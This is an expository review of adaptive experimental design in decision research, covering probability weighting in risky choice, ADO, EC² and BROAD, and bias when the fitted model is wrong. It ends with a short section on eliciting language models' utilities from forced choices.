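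Chang and his coauthors offer two possible explanations. One is a soft threshold below which money rapidly loses value, so that the delay matters less. The other is a threshold in time beyond which the delayed reward becomes much less attractive. Neither would produce a reversal by itself. As long as more money is always worth more and a longer wait always makes a reward less attractive, the chance of waiting moves in one direction, however sharp the threshold. The authors suggest that the effects of money and time interact, and a working model would have to specify how.

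The laboratory went on to compare GPAL and ADO in two experiments. *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior* (Chang, Pitt and Myung, 2020) proposed changes to existing discounting models to account for both patterns. This is the first of two uses that the 2019 paper anticipated for GPAL, which is to find out what the candidate models lack before going back to formulas. The second use, replacing formulas altogether, would give up the comparison of theories that ADO was built for.

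According to a viewer's comment on the 2020 talk, Chang reported that no model clearly outperformed the others on WAIC, a measure of predictive fit that penalizes flexibility. Chang suggested this may be because different people discount in different ways. A comparison that pools everyone can then end in a near tie even when each person's choices fit one of the models well.

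## Adaptive experiments on risky choice

The discounting experiments led some of ADO's developers to work without a fixed list of formulas. Their earlier work on risky choice, in which people choose between gambles with known odds, used such lists. Several of the competing formulas for risky choice are nearly identical, so the results depend heavily on which ones the experimenter includes.

### Gambles and weighted probabilities

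Economists' standard theory of risky choice is expected utility. A person attaches a utility u(x) to each payoff x, multiplies it by the payoff's probability, and adds up the products:

U = Σ p(x) u(x)

The person then takes the gamble with the higher total. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Both totals shrink by the same factor, so expected utility theory predicts that the person will still prefer the $3,000 gamble. In practice, many people switch to the $4,000 gamble. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, and it is related to the paradoxes that Maurice Allais described in 1953.

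Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, can account for the switch. It treats payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting more than equal gains, and it passes probabilities through a weighting function w. For three possible gains x₁ < x₂ < x₃ with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value of a gamble is

V = w(p₃) v(x₃) + [w(p₂ + p₃) − w(p₃)] v(x₂) + [1 − w(p₂ + p₃)] v(x₁)

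Here v(x) is the subjective value of a payoff x. The theory is called "cumulative" because the function w applies to the chance of getting at least a certain payoff. The original 1979 prospect theory weighted each probability separately, so, unlike the cumulative version, it could predict that people would choose a gamble that was worse in every respect.

With a typical weighting function, w(0.8) = 0.68, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.25. If v(x) is simply the dollar amount, an 80 percent chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,730, less than a certain $3,000. When the chances fall to 20 percent for $4,000 and 25 percent for $3,000, the gambles are worth about $1,020 and $880, so the preference switches to the $4,000 gamble.

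Four formulas for the weighting function matter here:

| Form | w(p) | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman | p^r / (p^r + (1 − p)^r)^(1/r) | r |
| Prelec, one parameter (Prelec-1) | e^(−(−ln p)^r) | r |
| Prelec, two parameters (Prelec-2) | e^(−s(−ln p)^r) | r, s |
| Linear in log odds | s p^r / (s p^r + (1 − p)^r) | r, s |

In all four forms, r sets the curvature. As *Self-Distancing Reduces Probability-Weighting Biases* explains for the Tversky-Kahneman form, probabilities are unchanged when r is 1, and when r is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The parameter s raises or lowers the whole curve. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec derived his two forms from axioms about preferences, starting from the common-ratio effect. The linear form is so named because the log odds of the weight, ln[w / (1 − w)], are a linear function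 of the log odds of the probability. *Probabilistic Inference* uses the same form but replaces s with the probability at which people weight correctly.

With suitable parameter values, the four curves are hard to tell apart:

| Form | w(0.1) | w(0.2) | w(0.5) | w(0.8) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (no weighting) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Tversky-Kahneman, r = 0.71 | 0.166 | 0.255 | 0.461 | 0.682 | 0.788 |
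| Prelec-1, r = 0.70 | 0.166 | 0.248 | 0.461 | 0.705 | 0.813 |
| Prelec-2, r = 0.66, s = 1.02 | 0.171 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| Linear in log odds, r = 0.67, s = 0.86 | 0.165 | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.685 | 0.789 |

The Tversky-Kahneman and linear curves in this table differ by less than 0.005 at every probability. Researchers must also use the same data to fit the other parts of the theory, the value function v and a rule for noisy choices. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, fitted all 256 combinations of twenty weighting functions, value functions and noise rules to experimental data. He found that these components interact, so how well a weighting function fits depends on the value function and noise rule used with it.

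### Recovering a form that is on the list

Cavagnaro and three colleagues first tried ADO on gambles in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* (*Management Science*, 2013). They simulated participants who followed one of four theories: expected utility, a variant called weighted expected utility, original prospect theory or cumulative prospect theory. ADO could tell the four apart when one of them was true.

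The same four researchers then took on the harder problem of separating the weighting functions, in a second 2013 study in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*. Their candidates were expected utility and the four forms above. Every gamble in the study used the same three gains and differed only in the probabilities. If v is the value of the middle gain on a scale where the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, the formula for a gamble's value reduces to

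V = (1 − v) w(p₃) + v w(p₂ + p₃)

The value function is reduced to a single number, v, so the researchers did not have to assume its shape. This removes one of the interactions that Stott found, but they still had to assume a noise rule.

Few gamble pairs help distinguish between the weighting functions. When the researchers compared two particular curves, using probabilities in steps of 0.05, the curves predicted different choices for 201 of 5,940 pairs, or about 3 percent. An experimenter who picked pairs at random would rarely choose a useful one.

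In the simulations, ADO conclusively separated the true form from its competitors. In simulated experiments with HILO, an established fixed design that repeats a small set of gamble pairs, the model probabilities stopped changing partway through. The researchers suggested that this may come from their assumption that each trial has its own independent error rate. Under that assumption, repeating a pair gives no information about how noisy the person is. Under a noise rule in which people make more errors when two gambles are close in value, repeated pairs would show how close the gambles are.

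### People, and a coin on the list

In the experiment with people, the best-fitting form varied across participants. Prelec-2 and linear in log odds were the most common.

Both of these have two parameters, and they won even though the Bayes factor penalizes flexibility. This may be because the one-parameter forms, Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec-1, always give an even chance a weight below one half when r is below 1. Fitting someone who treats a coin toss as better than even requires the extra parameter s, which can shift the curve upward. But the two-parameter forms would also tend to win if none of the candidates matched people's real weighting functions, because they can bend closer to an unknown shape. The result is good evidence that people differ in more than curvature, and much weaker evidence that they weight probabilities by either of the two formulas.

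The penalty for flexibility decided the result for two participants. A more complex form fitted best, but expected utility had the higher posterior probability because it is simpler. The size of the penalty depends on the parameter priors. The researchers let s range from 0 to 2 because the largest published estimate they could find was 1.40. If they had allowed values up to 4, the evidence for the two-parameter forms would have halved for most people. Halving the evidence could change a close result but not one with a Bayes factor above 100, which is decisive on Jeffreys' scale.

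The researchers also checked whether any of the theories described the choices at all, by repeating the analysis with a sixth candidate, a "null" model in which the person flips a coin on every trial. This mattered for only one participant, for whom the null model received a probability of 0.47. They suggested that this person may have misunderstood the instructions, stopped paying attention or chosen at random. If the six candidates began with equal probabilities, 0.47 means the combined evidence for the five theories was only 1.13 times the evidence for the null model, so even the best theory did hardly better than chance.

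The check detects people whose choices no candidate predicts, but a wrong theory can easily fit better than a coin. If errors occur on 25 percent of trials, the coin fits better only when the theory matches fewer than about 63 percent of a person's choices. A theory that matches 70 out of 100 is favored over the coin by about 2,000 to 1, even if a theory that was not a candidate would have matched 95.

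ADO's choice of questions weakens the check further. If two candidates predict opposite choices for a gamble pair, any answer agrees with one of them, even if the participant follows a rule that is not among the candidates. Over a whole experiment of such pairs, one of the two must match at least half the answers.

The experiment could not detect some misfits. The researchers left out every pair in which one gamble was better in all respects, because cumulative prospect theory never predicts the worse choice, whatever the weighting function. This made the experiment efficient, but it also meant that participants never had the chance to choose the worse gamble. All five theories also value each gamble by itself. In salience theory, a rival account, a payoff gets more attention when it contrasts strongly with the other gamble's payoff, and none of the candidates described a person who chooses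 that way.

A wrong assumption about noise can also lead a researcher to infer a probability weighting function where there is none. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) shows this for experiments in which people state the sure amount they consider equal to a gamble. Suppose someone follows expected utility but has shifting tastes, so that their utility is the square root of the money on half of all occasions and the square on the other half. For a 10 percent chance of $100, the person names $1 or about $32, which average about $16. For a 90 percent chance, the amounts are $81 and about $95, which average $88. A researcher who assumed fixed tastes would conclude that the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Wilcox's result doesn't carry over directly to the 2013 experiment, which used choices instead of sure amounts, but that experiment's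 five candidate models also assumed fixed tastes plus errors.

### Five candidates and thirty old answers

The null model, which predicts random choice, was added to the candidate set after the data were collected. This was possible because almost any set of choices can test such a model. Some simpler simulations in the appendix to the 2013 study show how much harder it is to add a real theory at that stage.

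These simulations compared only two candidates, expected utility and the Tversky-Kahneman form, and ran for 30 trials each. In the first, the simulated participant followed the Tversky-Kahneman form with r = 0.71 and made no errors. ADO chose gamble pairs that test whether a person becomes more cautious as a good outcome gets more likely, as in the common-ratio effect. In the second, the participant followed expected utility, and ADO spread the pairs out to test whether the person's attitude to risk stayed constant everywhere. The third simulation reused the Tversky-Kahneman participant but reversed a quarter of the choices at random. The probability of the true form still converged, though more slowly and with setbacks.

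The researchers then reanalyzed the 30 choices from the noisy simulation, starting with all five candidates at equal probabilities. After the 30 trials, the probability of the Tversky-Kahneman form, which had generated the data, had risen only from 0.20 to 0.29.

This is about what one would expect if the trials separated curved weighting from straight weighting but did little to distinguish the curves from one another. The odds between the Tversky-Kahneman form and expected utility depend only on the data and the two models' priors, so adding three more candidates should barely change them. If expected utility falls to nearly zero and the data don't distinguish the four curves at all, each curve ends with a probability of 0.25. The true form ended at 0.29, so the other three must have averaged about 0.24, and the odds in favor of the true form over a typical wrong curve were about 1.2 to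 1.

One gamble pair shows how this happens. Suppose the middle payoff is worth half as much as the top one, and a person can choose either the middle payoff for certain or a 55 percent chance of the top one. Expected utility values the gamble at 0.55 and the sure payoff at 0.50, so it predicts the gamble. The four curves in the earlier table value the gamble at between 0.48 and 0.50, so they all predict the sure payoff. If the person chooses the sure payoff, then with a 25 percent error rate the odds against expected utility triple, but the odds among the four curves do not change.

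If the simulated participant had followed the linear form from that table, the 30 choices would have looked almost the same, and the two-candidate analysis would have given the Tversky-Kahneman form a probability near 1. The reanalysis quantifies the warning that ADO's designs suit only the listed models. It also shows that an experimenter who later thinks of the missing theory cannot simply add it to an analysis of the old data. The researchers concluded that a larger set of candidates may need a more refined set of stimuli.

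The 0.29 comes from a single simulated run, and part of the shortfall may be due to noise and the small number of trials. The appendix has no matching 30-trial run in which ADO chose questions for all five candidates, a comparison that would have separated these causes. The study's main simulations show that ADO can find the right form when all five are included from the start.

### Cutting edges instead of gaining information

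Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), at the California Institute of Technology, developed a different adaptive method for separating theories of risky choice, called EC² (equivalence class edge cutting). In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, they showed that always asking the question with the highest information gain about the theory can be very inefficient, because two questions that are useless separately may be decisive together.

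The common-ratio effect is an example. Expected utility predicts that a person will be cautious on both questions or bold on both. Suppose a rival theory predicts that everyone switches, and that half the followers of each theory are cautious on the first question. One answer then leaves the odds between the theories unchanged, so each question alone has an expected information gain of zero, even though the two answers together would identify which theory the person follows. The same problem appeared in the example by Sloman and colleagues, in which a measurement that would have revealed a nuisance parameter scored zero.

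EC² lists the complete patterns of answers possible under each theory and draws an edge between any two patterns that belong to different theories. Each edge's weight is the product of the two patterns' probabilities. An answer rules out the patterns that contradict it and cuts every edge attached to them. EC² selects the question expected to cut the most weight. The example has four patterns, each with probability 1/4, and four edges, each with weight 1/16. A cautious first answer cuts three of the edges and leaves one pattern for each theory, so the question scores 3/16 instead of zero.

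To handle noisy answers, the method adds copies of each pattern with some answers flipped. Each copy still belongs to the theory it came from, so EC² only has to identify the right theory, not the exact set of mistakes. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes a successor that also updates probabilities by Bayes' rule but selects questions by a different rule, and reports another test on theories of risky choice.

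Golovin and his coauthors proved that EC² needs, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. If p is one in a thousand, the limit is about 15 times, which is a loose guarantee. The proof also assumes that the true hypothesis is one of those listed.

They tested a fast approximation of EC² on four theories: expected value, in which people maximize their average payoff; prospect theory; constant relative risk aversion, a one-parameter version of expected utility; and a theory in which people weigh a gamble's mean, variance and skewness. The payoffs were a $10 loss, nothing or a $10 gain. In 1,000 simulations with fixed parameter values, the approximation identified the true theory significantly more accurately than information gain, ADO's usual score, which in turn beat random questions.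 Three other common criteria did worse than random questions. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation, and both beat random questions. The approximation therefore had a clear advantage over information gain only when the parameters were fixed, which is the less realistic condition.

Eleven people then answered 30 questions each, and one of their choices, picked at random, determined their payment. Seven matched expected value best, two matched prospect theory, and one each matched the other two theories. The paper's text reads "7 out of 10," but its counts add up to 11. Golovin and his coauthors attribute the high number of expected-value types to the participants' quantitative ability. The person who matched the mean-variance-skewness theory stood out by choosing gambles that were worse in every respect. The 2013 ADO study could not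 have detected this behavior, because it never offered such a choice.

The parameter ranges in the uncertain simulations were narrow. Prospect theory's loss aversion, which is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, could only be between 2.1 and 2.3. Consider a person with a loss aversion of 1.4 who may accept or refuse a gamble to win or lose $10. Ignoring probability weighting, the person accepts if winning is more than 1.4 times as likely as losing. Expected value predicts acceptance whenever winning is more likely than losing, while prospect theory with this range predicts it only if winning is at least 2.1 times as likely. If the chances are 50 percent to win, 40 percent to lose and 10 percent for neither, the person refuses, as prospect theory predicts. If they are 60 percent to win and 40 percent to lose, the person accepts, as expected value predicts. With ranges this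 narrow, the choice of questions alone could determine whether such a person appears to follow expected value or prospect theory.

### BROAD

Ray, Golovin and colleagues, in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, applied EC² to six theories of risky choice. Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, gives the details in a doctoral thesis:

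| Theory | What determines a gamble's value | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average payoff | 0 |
| Constant relative risk aversion | Expected utility, with a power function of wealth plus payoff | 1 |
| Prospect theory | Gains and losses, with each probability weighted separately | 3 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Gains and losses, with cumulative weights | 3 |
| Mean-variance-skewness | Weighted sum of the three statistics | 3 |
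| Normalized mean-variance-skewness | The same, with standard deviation and standardized skewness | 3 |

The participants were 57 people from Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles. They received some money at the start, chose between pairs of gambles that included possible losses, and kept or lost money according to one of their choices. Most matched prospect theory best, and the next largest group matched expected value. There was little support for constant relative risk aversion or for the theories based on means and variances.

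In 2010, expected value had come out well ahead of prospect theory. Eleven people are too few to say much about a population, and the two experiments also differed in their participants and candidate theories. Both used the one-parameter Prelec curve for probability weighting, which Ray chose in BROAD to limit the number of features that varied between theories. This left out Prelec-2 and linear in log odds, the forms that won most often in the 2013 ADO experiment. Prospect theory came out ahead without them, so most participants probably did weight probabilities or dislike losses. But a participant whose curve needed the extra parameter may have ended up in the wrong group.

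In adaptive tests for money, a participant who realizes that early answers affect later gambles could misrepresent their preferences to get better offers. Memory experiments do not have this problem. Ray divided the 57 participants into groups of 27 and 30 and encouraged one group to try this kind of manipulation. The classifications of the two groups did not differ significantly, and Ray argues that manipulation is infeasible in practice. With groups of this size, though, the share of participants classified as any common type would have had to differ by about 26 percentage points to be significant, so a few successful manipulators would have gone unnoticed.

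Ray also used BROAD to compare five theories of discounting in 40 students. Most students matched a generalized hyperbolic curve, and the next largest group matched the exponential. Ray then reclassified the students with wider parameter ranges that allowed "hyper-patience." The first ranges had ruled such people out, much as the low cap on k did in the study of patients by Ahn and colleagues.

BROAD can strongly favor a wrong theory when the theory that describes a person is not among the candidates. Under its noise model, if each answer has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, every answer a theory gets wrong divides its likelihood by nine relative to a theory that gets it right. If one theory has missed 8 answers after 30 questions and its only rival has missed 10, the odds are 81 to 1 for the first theory, a posterior probability of almost 0.99. But a true theory should miss only about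 3 of the 30 answers, and the chance that it would miss 8 or more is under 1 percent, so the favored theory is probably wrong.

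## Simulated risky choice when the fitted theory is wrong

In their 2022 paper, Sloman and colleagues simulated people who chose gambles according to prospect theory, while the experimenter's model assumed expected utility. One version of the experiment used questions selected by ADO, and the other used randomly selected questions. Sun's earlier simulations had tested which of two wrong models ADO would favor. Sloman and colleagues used a single wrong model and tested whether ADO would find the parameter values with which that model predicts best.

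### A straight line through a curve

The researchers started with regression, where a formula gives ADO's choices exactly. The inputs x run from 0 to 100, and the generating process is quadratic:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 100. Each of 1,000 simulations drew new values for the three coefficients and ran for 100 trials. The misspecified model was a straight line, which omits β₂ but assumes the right amount of noise. The researchers also fitted a quadratic and a cubic model, which can both reproduce the true curve. They tested every fitted model on 100 new responses at inputs spread evenly over the whole range. Random sampling drew its trials from the same range.

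For the straight line, the expected information gain of testing input x is

½ log(1 + v(x) / σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's assumed noise, and v(x) is a variance that measures the remaining uncertainty about the line's height at x. ADO tests where that uncertainty is greatest. A small error in the slope barely moves the line near the middle of the data and moves it most at the ends, so in the long run ADO puts half of its trials at 0 and half at 100, as in the regression example from Rainforth and colleagues.

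The uncertainty v(x) depends on the assumed noise and the inputs ADO has already tested, but not on the responses. An experimenter could therefore list all 100 inputs before the first trial, and even odd responses would not make ADO test the middle.

Putting every trial at one end or the other of the input range works well if the true relationship is a straight line. The slope estimate becomes more precise as the inputs vary more, and this design gives them three times the variance of even sampling. ADO then needs only a third as many trials as random sampling to estimate the slope equally well.

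Now suppose the true curve is y = β₂x². The best straight line over the whole range is β₂(100x − 1,667), but a line fitted to responses at the two ends is β₂ · 100x. The fitted line is 1,667β₂ higher than the best line at every input, and its mean squared error is six times as large. More trials at the ends make the experimenter more certain of the fitted line without reducing this error.

Crowding the samples into a few inputs does not cause this problem when the model has the right shape. A quadratic model's most informative inputs are the two ends and the midpoint, and measuring those three points well determines the whole curve. In the simulations with the quadratic and cubic models, ADO reduced the prediction error faster than random sampling, and both methods eventually reached the error given by the best parameter values. With the straight-line model, ADO ended with a larger error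 than random sampling.

ADO can still do better than random sampling in a short experiment if the fitted line is only slightly wrong. Suppose β₂ is 0.005, so that the curve bends away from the line joining its ends by at most 12.5, an eighth of the noise's standard deviation. By the usual formulas for the error of a fitted line, ADO has a smaller error than random sampling for roughly the first 96 trials, because its more precise estimate outweighs the small bias. If β₂ is 0.01, this advantage lasts for about 24 trials. If it is 0.1, random sampling is better from the start.

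### Measuring the bias

Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response that occurred. They defined active learning bias as

(expected loss after adaptive learning) / (expected loss at the best parameter values) − 1

Both losses are averages over the target stimuli, the ones the researcher wants to make predictions about. The best parameter values minimize this average loss, and estimates from random samples of the target stimuli approach them as trials accumulate. A bias of zero means that ADO also reaches these values, and a bias of 0.2 means that its loss is 20 percent higher than the minimum.

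For the curve with β₂ = 0.1, the best line has an expected loss of 6.30 and the line through the ends has 7.69, so the bias is 0.22. This value depends on the units of y. If the experimenter recorded y in hundreds, the two losses would be 1.70 and 3.09, and the same line would have a bias of 0.82. The measure is sound for comparing simulations that share a scale, and the problem does not arise for yes-or-no choices, which have no units.

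Their measure of misspecification is the KL divergence from the true process to the best version of the model, averaged over the target stimuli:

Misspecification = ∫ D( f(x) ‖ m(x, θ*) ) g(x) dx

Here f(x) is the true distribution of responses at x, m(x, θ*) is the model's distribution at its best parameter values θ*, and g(x) is how often x occurs in the target. If every parameter value counts as a separate candidate, this is the distance to the nearest candidate. The theory and the target determine it, so no experiment can reduce it.

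Across the 1,000 simulations, bias increased with misspecification, as it did when the researchers fitted a quadratic model to a cubic process. They had expected this because they thought a more mistaken model would choose worse stimuli. That cannot be the explanation in linear regression, because ADO picks the same inputs however curved the truth is. In the example, the line through the ends has a mean squared error six times that of the best line, so each unit of misspecification adds five units of loss, whatever the value of β₂.

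### Expected utility fitted to prospect theory

For the risky-choice simulations, Sloman and colleagues generated 200 random gambles. Each offered a probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise a loss of L, and the alternative was no change for certain. The fitted theory was a simple form of expected utility:

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

The chance of accepting the gamble is 1 / (1 + e^(−εV)). The researchers fixed ε, which sets how consistent the choices are, at 1. The only unknown was α, which sets how strongly the size of an amount matters. It had a flat prior between 0 and 1.

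The simulated participants followed cumulative prospect theory instead:

V = w(p)G^α − w(1 − p)ΛL^α

Λ is loss aversion, which varied between 1 and 2, and w is Prelec's one-parameter weighting function. The researchers made sure that no value of α in the fitted theory could reproduce the participant's behavior. Each of the 1,000 simulated experiments ran for 100 trials, and the loss covered the responses to all 200 gambles.

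In the control condition, where the simulated participants followed expected utility, ADO and random sampling both came close to the lowest possible loss, and ADO got there sooner. When the participants followed prospect theory, ADO consistently ended with a higher loss than random sampling. The bias again tended to grow with misspecification, but the relationship was weaker than in regression. This may be because ADO's choices here depend on earlier answers, so two equally misspecified simulations can end up with different questions.

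Two gambles illustrate how the choice of questions can distort α. Gamble A offers a 30 percent chance of winning $100 and a 70 percent chance of losing $20. Gamble B offers a 70 percent chance of winning $10 and a 30 percent chance of losing $50. A person who has an α of 0.65 and a loss aversion of 1.5, and who weights probabilities correctly, would refuse A 80 percent of the time and B 93 percent.

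Expected utility has no parameter for loss aversion, so α has to account for the refusals. Someone who refuses A seems to care little about the size of amounts, because the $100 prize did not tempt them, while someone who refuses B seems to care a great deal, because the $50 loss put them off.

| Gambles used to fit α | Fitted α | Predicted acceptance of A | Predicted acceptance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
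| Only A | 0.26 | 37% | 61% |
| Only B | 0.81 | 99% | 7% |
| Both, equally often | 0.53 | 50% | 50% |
| The person's real choices | | 20% | 7% |

If the researcher wants to predict choices on both gambles, the best value of α is 0.53, although the theory then predicts about a 50% chance of accepting each. If the experiment asked mostly about A, the fitted theory would do worse, because it would predict that the person usually accepts B. ADO selects the question that is expected to narrow down α the most, and this rule does not keep the mix of questions close to the mix the researcher cares about.

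The bias also matters beyond prediction because psychologists read a parameter like α as a trait of the person, and in this example the same person could score 0.26 or 0.81. Sloman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of traits such as risk-seeking or impulsivity could lead to poor treatment recommendations.

### Why assuming noisier responses helped

The bias shrank when the fitted model assumed noisier responses than the real ones. In the regression problem, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 without changing the real noise gave ADO and random sampling almost the same final loss. In the risky-choice problem, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1, which makes choices closer to coin tosses, also reduced the bias. In a third problem, where a straight-line model was fitted to yes-or-no responses from a quadratic process, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

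The researchers considered two explanations for why assuming more noise reduced the bias. A noisier model spreads its predictions more widely, so they overlap more with the real responses, which should reduce misspecification. But the assumed noise also enters ADO's score, so it could have led ADO to choose better inputs. To separate these, the researchers repeated the regression simulations with the inputs ADO had chosen under the lower noise level and analyzed the responses under the higher one. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the improvement came almost entirely from the wider predictions.

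How the wider predictions help is less clear than the paper suggests. Its evidence for reduced misspecification is that the largest misspecification in any simulation fell from 4.44 to 1.85. But a model with ten times the real standard deviation has a KL divergence of at least 1.81 from the truth, even if its curve is exactly right. For the curve with β₂ = 0.1, the extra noise raises misspecification from 0.28 to 1.81. Reduced misspecification can therefore explain the improvement only for the most strongly curved processes.

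A simpler explanation is that the loss divides each squared error by the assumed variance. Suppose the experimenter draws the same line through the ends in both analyses. Its bias is 0.22 with the right noise level. If the assumed standard deviation is ten times larger, the loss weights the line's errors a hundred times less and the bias drops to 0.002, although the line is just as far from the curve. The noisier model also predicts worse overall. Its loss is 7.83 even at the best parameter values, compared with 7.69 for the biased line with the right noise level.

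The risky-choice model has a similar problem. If a gamble has a value V of 5, a participant with an ε of 1 accepts it 99 percent of the time, but a model with the same α and an ε of 0.1 predicts 62 percent.

Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy weakens the conclusions a researcher can draw from limited data. In regression, if the assumed standard deviation is ten times too large, each response gets a hundredth of the weight it should, so 100 trials count only as much as one should. Researchers use ADO to reduce the number of trials they need, and the remedy removes most of that advantage.

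Choosing the noise level is also a problem. Many choice models estimate ε from the data, a case the authors leave to future work. The regression example suggests that data collected with ADO may be a poor guide to the noise level. Because ADO places trials only at the two ends, the residual standard deviation around the line is just that of the real noise, 100. With β₂ = 0.1, random sampling would give a residual standard deviation of about 125, which is at least a hint that the line is wrong.

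The authors also suggest statistical tests for misspecification, flexible methods such as GPAL, and some exploratory trials that don't follow ADO's score. The regression example gives an idea of how much exploratory trials could help. Making a fifth of the trials random cuts the squared error that ADO adds beyond that of the best line by 36 percent, and making half of them random cuts it by 75 percent. If the straight line is correct, making half of the trials random raises the variance of the slope estimate by 50 percent. That increase seems acceptable unless the experimenter has strong grounds to trust the model.

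### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Tang and Sloman base their proposed score on splitting a fitted model's squared error into three parts: the error that remains at the best parameter values, the distance between the fitted model and that best version, and an interaction between the two. The interaction is negative when the two errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The score therefore multiplies a design's expected information gain by two factors, one for how closely the design resembles the target stimuli and one for how likely it is to produce this cancellation.

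The paper compares the new score with standard ADO and random sampling in three simulated problems, which were fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve with ten trials, locating two sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. The new score had the lowest prediction error in all three, though the paper presents these results as curves without a table of error sizes. In the regression problem, the new score had lower error than random sampling, and standard ADO had higher error than random sampling, at both degrees of misspecification tried. The new score's advantage shrank as misspecification grew.

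In the regression problem, no choice of inputs can bring the mean squared error, excluding noise, below the best straight line's 5.7. A line through the two ends has an error of 34. Random sampling already comes close to 5.7, so most of the available gain comes from moving away from the ends. A straight line's errors also cannot cancel on average over the target, because the best line's errors there are uncorrelated with any other straight line. The new score must therefore have done better by finding a line closer to the best one.

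The score has settings that the experimenter must choose in advance, and the right choice varied between problems. The score did worse than random sampling in the sound problem when the weight on resembling the target was largest, and in the drug problem when that weight was smallest. The experimenter must also know the target stimuli beforehand, which is reasonable for a fixed set of 200 gambles but harder for a general claim about how people treat risk.

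Barlas and colleagues tested their loss-function method, generalized Bayesian design, in a preference experiment with simulated people. Each person compared two baskets of three goods and rated the strength of their preference from 0 to 1. After ten questions, the model predicted the person's answers to new ones. In one condition, the simulation pushed about 40 percent of the answers sharply downward. The average prediction error was then 0.205 for standard ADO and 0.150 for the new method, which is 27 percent lower.

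Random questions with the same robust update did almost as well, with an error of 0.155, compared with 0.189 for standard ADO's questions with that update. In this problem, the gain came from updating more cautiously and from dropping ADO's usual questions. The new way of choosing questions did little better than choosing them at random.

In their drug problem, which had only five blood samples, the robust method predicted worse than standard ADO when the model was right. The distance between the predicted and real distributions of readings was 0.348 for their preferred version of the method and 0.111 for standard ADO. When half of the readings were corrupt, the distances were 0.367 and 0.516. The experimenter therefore has to guess how likely corruption is before choosing a method.

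Barlas and colleagues also tried Tang and Sloman's score on a regression problem with corrupt readings. It did worse than standard ADO, with a distance of 0.721, compared with 0.548 for standard ADO and 0.480 for the generalized method. They suggest that the score has no way to discard information from outliers. A method meant to correct for a wrong curve may therefore make results worse when the actual problem is bad data.

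Abdulsamad and colleagues claim that their worst-case (maximin) approach gives better designs and more accurate estimates of uncertainty. They tested it on two problems whose exact answers can be computed. In the first, the experimenter fits a straight line to data whose noise produces more extreme values than the model assumes. In the second, an A/B test, the experimenter divides 100 people between two versions and estimates each version's success rate, but the rates vary more than the model allows. The standard method's uncertainty intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have, and the more cautious update corrected much of this.

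The improvement in the estimates varied. The table gives the error in each problem and the results from the preference experiment. The maximin figures are for the best of five levels of caution, and a real experimenter could not know in advance which level that would be.

| Problem | What the model got wrong | Standard ADO | Robust method | Random stimuli, robust update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, Barlas and colleagues | Corrupted answers | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
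| Preferences, Barlas and colleagues | Nothing | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.131 |
| Straight line, Abdulsamad and colleagues | Extreme noise | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.462 |
| A/B test, Abdulsamad and colleagues | Varying success rates | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.090 |

The A/B test had the largest proportional gain, about a third, but at the levels of caution with the lowest error, the method gave all 100 people the same version. The estimate for the other version came entirely from the prior. This worked because the simulation drew the true success rates from that same prior. An experimenter whose prior was wrong would have no data to correct it.

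In the straight-line problem, the robust method improved on standard ADO by only 4 percent. Choosing informative inputs instead of random ones made a far larger difference. With the ordinary update, random inputs had an error of 0.682, more than two and a half times that of the standard optimal design. Sloman and colleagues found the opposite when they fitted a line to a curve. In this problem, the average response did follow a straight line and the model was wrong only about the noise, so the ends of the range were still the best places to measure.

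## Adaptive tests of AI systems

Researchers now ask similar questions of large language models. They have the models choose between gambles, between sums of money at different delays, and between events in the world, and infer the models' preferences from the choices. Developers might use such tests to look for unintended goals. Most of these studies fit one formula or compare a few, and some also choose their questions adaptively, so they too can reach wrong conclusions if every formula they consider is wrong.

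### Utilities from forced choices

The closest relative of ADO comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%," and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They presented the options in both orders and counted how often each one won. Their formula gives every event a utility that varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

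P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which GPAL also uses to turn scores into probabilities.

The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers chose pairs adaptively. They started with random pairs and fitted the utilities. They then chose a batch of untested pairs whose events had similar fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those pairs, and refitted the utilities. This gave more accurate utilities than asking the same number of questions about random pairs.

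The formula fitted more capable systems better. In the largest systems, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a system prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and his coauthors concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

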